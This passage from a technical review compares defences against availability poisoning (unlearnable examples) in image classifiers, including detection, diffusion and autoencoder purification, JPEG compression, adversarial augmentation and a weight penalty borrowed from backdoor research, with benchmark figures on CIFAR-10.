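| ResNet-18 trained on darkened images | 49.08% | 97.85% to 100% |
| ResNet-18 trained on brightened images | 42.12% | 99.20% to 100% |

These gaps are large. The two-layer network also detected all six poisons on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while the linear model missed two on CIFAR-100. Training on darkened images still gave accuracies above 70% when only 60% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but most of the poisons went undetected when 40% was poisoned.

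The 70% threshold is suitable only for hard tasks. A linear model classifies well over 70% of clean handwritten digits correctly, so the first detector would raise a false alarm on them. Zhu, Yu and Gao found no false alarms at that threshold, but they tested only three clean datasets. The trainer also has to limit data augmentation, the random changes she would normally make to images during training. With strong augmentation, the two-layer network fitted 27.28% of images with sample-wise error-minimising noise and 27.41% of clean ones, so the test no longer worked.

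The detectors are mainly useful to a trainer who has no clean images, because one with a few dozen photographs of her own can detect poisoning by measuring the network's accuracy on them. Detecting the poisoning also doesn't improve the network. Zhu, Yu and Gao use a separate method to recover accuracy.

### From detection to accuracy

Detecting the poisoned images is most of the work of defending against a backdoor, because the trainer can then delete them and train on the rest. With unlearnable examples, deletion tends to reduce accuracy slightly. In Huang and colleagues' mixture of 10,000 clean images and 40,000 with sample-wise noise, detecting and deleting every unlearnable image would have lowered accuracy by 2.55 points.

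Yu, Zheng and colleagues therefore purify the flagged images instead of deleting them. They use DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. These are the resulting clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five poisons.

| Treatment | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.78% | 87.47% |
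| Purify every image | 85.64% | 85.91% |
| Purify only the flagged images | 92.17% | 90.61% |

Detection and purification together add 0.4 points at 60% and 3.1 points at 80%. There isn't much more to gain, because a network trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data already learns well from the clean part.

Purifying only the flagged images has a smaller advantage over purifying everything than the averages suggest, because much of the difference comes from the one-pixel shortcut. With 80% of the data poisoned this way, purifying every image gave 70.39% accuracy, compared with 87.17% with no defence. Across the other four poisons, accuracy averaged 90.8% when only the flagged images were purified and 89.8% when all of them were. In a fully poisoned dataset, even this advantage would disappear because a perfect detector would flag every image, so any recovery would have to come from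 the purification.

### Trigger overfitting

The fullest attempt to apply ideas from backdoor research to unlearnable examples comes from work on a third problem, catastrophic overfitting. Adversarial training, which makes a network robust to perturbed images, usually computes each perturbation in several gradient steps. Fast adversarial training saves time by taking a single step, but it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes very good at resisting the one-step attack but defenceless against stronger ones.

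*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. At its best, the network classified 34.31% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 26.01% under a ten-step attack. By the end of training, its accuracy had risen to 76.62% under the one-step attack and fallen to zero under the ten-step attack.

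Their explanation is that the one-step perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each image's class, and that the network uses this pattern to predict the class. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that pushes new perturbations away from that average. With this term, catastrophic overfitting didn't occur, and the network ended with 33.99% accuracy under the ten-step attack.

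On this basis, they group catastrophic overfitting, backdoors and unlearnable examples as "trigger overfitting", in which the network relies too much on a trigger-like pattern. They call catastrophic overfitting a weak-trigger variant of unlearnable examples, because the network still classifies many clean images correctly. They also report that, with unlearnable examples, clean accuracy stays normal while the noise is weak and collapses once the noise passes a critical strength.

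Trigger strength is a reasonable way to compare catastrophic overfitting with unlearnable examples, but it doesn't explain why backdoored networks do well on clean images. The BadNets trigger works 99.97% of the time, yet clean accuracy stays above 93% because the network learned the real task from the many images without a trigger. The word "trigger" doesn't convey the share of poisoned images or the correctness of their labels, which matter at least as much as strength.

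### Fine-tuning on the wrong problem

Zhao and colleagues tried five kinds of fine-tuning from backdoor research. Once a network showed catastrophic overfitting, they trained all or some of its layers on clean images for one epoch. In some cases they first reset the early layers to random values. With the basic form of fast adversarial training, all three runs that fine-tuned every layer ended without overfitting, with 73.79% clean accuracy and 34.35% accuracy under the ten-step attack. Fine-tuning only the early layers failed in all three runs. Zhao and colleagues add that catastrophic overfitting tends to return as adversarial training continues.

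These experiments covered only catastrophic overfitting, so they are weak evidence about unlearnable examples. The overfitted network already had 80.80% clean accuracy before fine-tuning, whereas a network trained on unlearnable examples might have 10%. The trainer also had a full set of clean images, because in adversarial training the trainer makes the perturbations.

### A penalty on outlying weights

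One of their methods does need no clean data, and they did test it on unlearnable examples. When they examined networks with catastrophic overfitting, they found some weights much further from the layer's average than in a normal network. Some backdoor attacks work by tampering with a network's weights, and this gave them the idea of penalising such outliers during training. For every convolutional layer $l$ with weights $W_l$, they add to the loss

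$$\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+\alpha}-\eta\right)|w-\bar w_l|,\qquad \bar w_l=\frac{1}{|W_l|}\sum_{w\in W_l}|w|.$$

Here $\bar w_l$ is the average size of the layer's weights, $\alpha$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta$ is 10. The exponential makes the penalty negligible for ordinary weights and large for extreme ones. A weight twice the average size differs from $\bar w_l$ by one average, so the exponential is $e^{1-10}\approx 0.0001$. At eleven times the average it is $e^0=1$, and at thirteen times it is $e^2\approx 7.4$.

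It prevented catastrophic overfitting in all the CIFAR-10 runs with a ResNet-18. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not, and clipping large weights made training unstable.

They then trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 with class-wise noise at three budgets, made by Huang and colleagues' method. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Noise budget | Ordinary training | Weight penalty | Adversarial training |
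|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |
| Training time | 15.4 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 36.8 minutes |

At the two lower budgets, the penalty recovers as much accuracy as adversarial training in less than half the time. At 8/255, the usual budget for unlearnable examples, it recovers only about half as much.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to stronger noise, which lets the network link the pattern directly to the label without abnormal weights. At the extreme, with unlimited perturbations, the images amount to a different dataset, which a network can learn with normal weights, so the penalty has no effect. They add that class-wise noise tends to imitate the real features of a class, with the same result.

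The first part of this explanation is convincing. A neuron multiplies the pattern by its weights, so a pattern half as strong needs weights twice as large to produce the same response, and fainter noise should produce more outliers. This would also explain why the penalty does so much better at 6/255 than at 8/255, although ordinary training gives about 10% at both. The network relies completely on the cue in either case but needs larger weights to respond to the fainter one. Counting the outlying weights at each budget would test this.

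A lower $\eta$ might catch the smaller outliers at 8/255, but in the experiments on catastrophic overfitting, setting it too low also held back normal weights and made the network worse. A poisoner who knows about the penalty can simply use the full 8/255.

These are good results for a method that needs no clean images, but they don't show that a backdoor defence transfers, because the penalty was designed to address catastrophic overfitting and was only inspired by backdoor research. It also acts throughout training, so it can't repair a network that is already trained.

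### Can random noise undo the poison?

Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty only on class-wise noise because they regard sample-wise noise as already solved. They report that adding uniform random noise to the poisoned images raises a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22%. Ordinary training on clean data gives about 94.8%, so this would restore almost all the lost accuracy with no clean images and almost no extra computation.

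Their discussion makes the claim in one sentence and doesn't say how strong the random noise was or whether they redrew it each epoch. The claim is also hard to reconcile with why unlearnable noise works. In the linear example with class-wise patterns, the poisoner's pattern adds about 3.0 to the score of the right class. Uniform random noise of up to 8/255 would typically change that score by only 0.03, because its 3,072 contributions mostly cancel. Sample-wise patterns have less in common within a class and may be more fragile, but a linear model can still separate them perfectly. Random noise strong enough to mask them would presumably also make the photographs harder to learn, and an accuracy of 94.22% leaves almost no room for that.

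The closest comparison is an experiment by Zhu, Yu and Gao, who added adversarial noise computed on a two-layer network. This raised clean accuracy from 10.09% to only 10.72% on data poisoned with sample-wise error-minimising noise, but from 10.00% to 90.07% on another poison. Adversarial noise isn't random noise, so the experiment neither refutes nor supports the claim. Anyone with the poisoned dataset could check the figure with one ordinary training run per noise level, and a trainer shouldn't rely on it until someone has.

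## How the defences designed for availability poisoning compare

Most defences against availability poisoning need no clean images. The trainer alters the poisoned images or the training procedure, then trains a new network from scratch. For a trainer who still has the poisoned images, a backdoor defence is worth using only if it outperforms these methods.

Qin and colleagues compared defences designed for availability poisoning on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and nine poisons, with noise added to every training image. The same network reaches 94.32% accuracy when trained on clean data.

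| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial augmentation | Diffusion purification | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 20.78% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% |
| Hypocritical | 70.38% | 63.35% | 85.21% | 88.44% | 85.94% | 81.49% |
| Deep Confuse | 15.19% | 85.55% | 83.57% | 92.17% | 82.10% | 76.85% |
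| Neural tangent | 22.76% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 69.70% |
| Targeted adversarial (TAP) | 6.27% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% |
| Separable patch noise | 13.06% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% |
| Autoregressive | 11.74% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.69% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% |
| Average | 21.4% | 59.4% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 81.3% | 71.7% |

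(Hypocritical noise is error-minimising noise made with a network that has already been trained. Deep Confuse trains a separate network to produce the noise.)

Adversarial augmentation has the highest average accuracy and never falls below 77%. JPEG compression takes far less computation and does as well on average as diffusion purification. A repair method borrowed from backdoor research would have to reach about 88% accuracy across many poisons to be competitive, and it would also need clean images, which most of these methods don't need. Qin and colleagues call the two fields closely connected, but the 2023 version of their benchmark includes no backdoor repair method.

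### Compressing the images

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. At low quality the rounding is coarse, especially for fine patterns, so much of the poison's faint noise rounds to zero while larger shapes, such as the outline of a bird, survive. Qin and colleagues used a quality setting of 10 out of 100.

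The rounding also removes real detail. In their work on purification, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and got 94.57% accuracy, but only 85.47% when they compressed the images first. JPEG's scores of 80% to 85% in the table are therefore close to the best it can do. The compression removes most of the poison's effect, and the remaining loss comes mainly from the damage to the photographs.

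Greyscale conversion reduces accuracy less, leaving it at 92.74% on clean data, but it helps only if the noise depends on differences in colour. This is evidently true of Qin and colleagues' version of error-minimising noise but not of TAP's noise.

JPEG compression and greyscale conversion both work less well against a stronger poison. When Qin and colleagues doubled the budget of error-minimising noise to 16/255, accuracy fell to 55.96% with JPEG and 76.76% with greyscale, while adversarial augmentation still gave 88.09%. But noise this strong is easier to see, which is a drawback for someone who wants to publish presentable photographs.

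### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right].$$

Adversarial training uses the objective for error-minimising noise, but with the inner minimum replaced by a maximum. At every step, the trainer adds the small perturbation that most raises the loss. If the poisoner's pattern is no larger than the largest perturbation the trainer allows, the trainer can cancel or disguise it, so the network has to learn more robust features.

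Adversarial training gives only 14.95% accuracy against the one-pixel shortcut, hardly different from no defence. The shortcut often sets a single pixel to its maximum value, and a perturbation of eight levels can't hide that. Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute and limits accuracy even without poisoning, since Yu and colleagues got 85.17% with it on clean data.

Adversarial augmentation keeps the idea of a worst case but replaces small perturbations with large random changes to the image. The trainer makes several altered copies $T_1(x),\dots,T_K(x)$ of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

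$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{k\le K}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(T_k(x)),y)\right].$$

The method in Qin and colleagues' table is their own, UEraser, which makes altered copies of images using three kinds of change, including shuffling the colour channels. While the network relies on the noise, its loss is low on copies in which the noise has survived, so the copy with the highest loss is probably one in which the changes have destroyed the noise. UEraser needs the extra copies mainly early in training, before the network has settled on the noise as a shortcut.

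Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to choose the changes more systematically, from a list of up to 18. They first train a surrogate network $f_w$ on the poisoned images until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it. Next they search by gradient for the combination of changes $T$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(f_w(T(x)),y)-\lambda_1\|\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\|^2-\lambda_2\|T(x)-x\|^2,$$

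where $\phi$ gives the image's features in another trained network and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. The first term rewards changes that break the shortcut, and the penalties keep the picture recognisable.

On error-minimising noise, the search led to 80.0% clean accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random choices from the same list and 83.88% for UEraser. When Dang and colleagues reused the changes found for error-minimising noise on autoregressive noise, accuracy was only 22.10%. In practice, though, a trainer would run the search on her own dataset. When they did this for the neural tangent attack, accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%. This 2026 method therefore doesn't improve on UEraser, which dates from 2023.

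### An augmentation already proposed for backdoors

Borgnia and colleagues had proposed two strong augmentations, mixup and CutMix, as defences against both backdoors and other poisoning. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image takes up.

Qin and colleagues' benchmark directly tests whether mixup and CutMix transfer to availability poisoning, and they mostly fail. Against error-minimising noise, test accuracy is 31.14% with mixup and 22.28% with CutMix. Averaged over the nine poisons, the two reach 32% and 28%, compared with 21% for no defence. They probably fail because a mixture of two poisoned images still contains both patterns, and each pattern predicts its part of the mixed label. With a rare backdoor trigger, most of the images being mixed would be clean.

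CutMix raises accuracy on the one-pixel shortcut from 14.69% to 64.72%, perhaps because the pasted piece often covers the altered pixel or separates it from the rest of its image. JPEG compression does better even on this attack.

There is better evidence that adversarial training works against both attacks. It restores most of the accuracy lost to seven of the nine poisons here. In Souri and colleagues' test, it also weakened the Sleeper Agent backdoor, though the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

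### Purifying with only the poisoned images

Yu and colleagues' method removes the noise without any outside data. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short, slightly random code and a decoder network reconstructs the image from that code. Training penalises codes that carry too much information, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal one.

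Their theory explains why a tight limit should remove shortcuts first. Take one feature in a two-class problem, with class averages $2\delta$ apart and a spread of $\sigma$ within each class, and let $r=\delta/\sigma$. After rescaling, its divergence from a standard normal lies between

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2).$$

A weak cue with $r=0.5$ has a divergence of at most 0.11, while a shortcut with $r=10$, which separates the classes almost perfectly, has a divergence of at least 1.6. Under a tight limit on divergence, the autoencoder must therefore distort the shortcut much more. The same applies to any genuine feature that separates the classes this well, but few properties of a photograph do.

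The full method works in two stages.

1. Train the autoencoder on the poisoned images with a tight limit. The reconstructions are poor, so most of the noise remains in the difference between each image and its reconstruction. A second decoder learns to predict that difference from the code and one learned vector per class.
2. Subtract the predicted noise from the images.
3. Train a new autoencoder on the results with a looser limit, subtract its predicted noise as well, and run the images through it once more. The final reconstructions become the training set.

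The second decoder can recover the noise because noise patterns within a class tend to be alike, while the details of the photographs differ. Yu and colleagues added the recovered error-minimising noise to clean CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on these images scored 9.6% on clean test images, so the recovered noise still worked as a poison.

Networks trained on the purified images averaged 90.01% accuracy across eight poisons on CIFAR-10, with a low of 86.38%. In the same experiments, JPEG averaged 82.64%, diffusion purification 84.67% and adversarial training 74.68%. The first stage is particularly important for the one-pixel shortcut, where accuracy falls from 88.95% to 51.71% without it. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method averaged 75.00% over four poisons, compared with 64.21% for the best of three compression methods chosen separately for each poison.

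The trainer does need to know roughly how strong the noise is, because Yu and colleagues set the limits by how closely the reconstructions should match the poisoned images, but this doesn't require clean images. Yu and colleagues' result is higher than Qin and colleagues' 88%. It is therefore a harder benchmark for backdoor repairs, because 500 trusted images could add little accuracy to it.

### Clean data inside the tools

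Diffusion purification has a less obvious cost. If $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the poison and $\varepsilon$ standard Gaussian noise, the image after $t$ steps of added noise is

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. With too few steps, some of the poison survives, and with too many, the bird does not.

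The diffusion model can remove this noise only because it has learned what clean images look like. AVATAR, the purifier in the comparisons above, learned this from the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images, which are the originals of the poisoned ones. A trainer who had those originals wouldn't need a purifier, because she could train on them using the correct labels from the poisoned dataset.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used less clean data in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*. They trained their diffusion model on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, without labels, and reached 93.1% accuracy on error-minimising noise. They measured accuracy on the same images, so the diffusion model had already seen the test set.

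Jiang and colleagues' experiments with other image collections avoid this problem. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, still gave 92.1%, and one trained only on photographs of house numbers gave 89.3%. Training on house numbers can't teach a model how to restore a bird, so the content must come from the poisoned image itself. During denoising, their method pulls each image towards its poisoned version, comparing both the pixels and the features in a separate network. In the house-number case, it may work more like a sophisticated smoothing filter than a model of clean photographs.

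A backdoor repair needs clean images that resemble the task, usually with correct labels, whereas a purifier can use unlabelled images of something else, and an old public collection is enough. The same images may also be more useful for purification. For comparison, Huang and colleagues got 84.30% accuracy by training on 10,000 clean, labelled CIFAR-10 images alone. The purifier's images must still be unpoisoned, because a diffusion model trained on noisy images could learn to reproduce the noise.

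House numbers were less useful as training data for a harder task. On CIFAR-100 with error-minimising noise, a diffusion model trained on them gave 52.9%, compared with 66.9% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

Defences that use a pretrained classifier also rely on clean data. Dang and colleagues' penalty on changes to an image's features uses a network trained on ImageNet, so their method depends on some outside data. A trainer can also start her own classifier from ImageNet weights, hoping they will remove the need for a clean set.

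*When Priors Backfire* reports that pretrained weights recovered only part of the accuracy lost to error-minimising noise, and that an attack designed for pretrained networks brought accuracy back down to near chance. The weights supply useful features, but the network still learns from the poisoned images which features go with which label. Clean images of the task would correct those associations.

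### How firm the scores are

Different groups report very different results for the same defence on error-minimising noise. Greyscale conversion gave 92.03% in Qin and colleagues' tests and 93.0% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, but 19.50% in Yu and colleagues'. Adversarial augmentation gave 93.61%, 90.8% and 67.11% in the same three studies, respectively, and 83.88% in Dang and colleagues' tests. Results for diffusion purification range from 75.62% to 91.0%.

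Some of the difference between the two groups' results comes from training. Yu and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and reported the result from the last one, while Dang and colleagues trained for 200. The groups may also have generated the noise differently, which could explain the greyscale result, since that method has few settings to get wrong. JPEG's scores vary the least among the image treatments, ranging from 80.72% to 85.61%.

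A backdoor defence tested on unlearnable examples could therefore appear 20 points better or worse than existing defences, depending on which paper's baseline results it is compared with. A fair comparison would require rerunning JPEG, adversarial augmentation and the autoencoder on the same poisoned images.

### Poisons without a pixel budget

All these defences do worse when the poisoner uses something other than small added noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, studied CUDA, a poison that filters every image in a class with the same slight blur. The blur has no set limit on how much it can change a pixel, but the images still look fairly normal. Because it multiplies and mixes the existing pixel values, a defence has no fixed pattern to subtract.

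A ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images reached 26.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Diffusion purification raised this to 30.67%, adversarial augmentation to 39.85%, JPEG to 45.10% and adversarial training to 50.59%. Differentially private training, a general defence against poisoning that limits the influence of individual images, gave 25.50%.

Li and colleagues designed a countermeasure for this kind of poison. For every pixel, it picks a random point up to two pixels away in each direction and blends the four pixels nearest that point. Images of the same class no longer share a consistent blur, and accuracy rises to 71.90%. Li and colleagues suggest using the countermeasure only after a detector has found the dark edges that such filters leave. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right about 88% to 91% of the time.

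They also state that all existing defences, including the rate-constrained autoencoder, fail against these poisons, but their comparison has no result for the autoencoder. It may well do badly, because its second decoder assumes that the poison is added to the image, but its tight limit on information might still help.

Poisoners have also adapted in other ways. Zhang and colleagues list ARMOR, a 2026 attack designed to withstand data augmentation, and IRP, which exploits flaws in image restoration. The averages of 88% and 90% come mostly from older poisons, so a trainer whose attacker knows the current defences should expect lower figures. A backdoor defence that worked against CUDA or ARMOR would be valuable even if JPEG worked better against error-minimising noise.

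### When only the finished network is left

Every method in this comparison needs the training images, so a trainer can't use any of them if she has only the finished network, perhaps because a supplier won't share the data or someone has deleted it. If she also has a few trusted samples, her only alternative to a backdoor-style repair is to train a new network on those samples alone.

A buyer is unlikely to keep a network that fails on everything, because testing it on twenty photographs would reveal the failure. She is more likely to have a network with good overall accuracy that fails on a few classes because only their training images carried noise. For example, Huang and colleagues' face-recognition network recognised most people but usually failed on the 50 whose photographs carried noise.

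That network's features were still good enough to tell whether two photographs of those 50 people matched, so a few clean photographs of each person might be enough to repair it by refitting the last layer. Pruning looks less suitable because it could delete the network's response to the noise but couldn't connect a person's real features to the right name. This is an inference from the verification result and the refitting experiments, since Huang and colleagues didn't try to repair the network.
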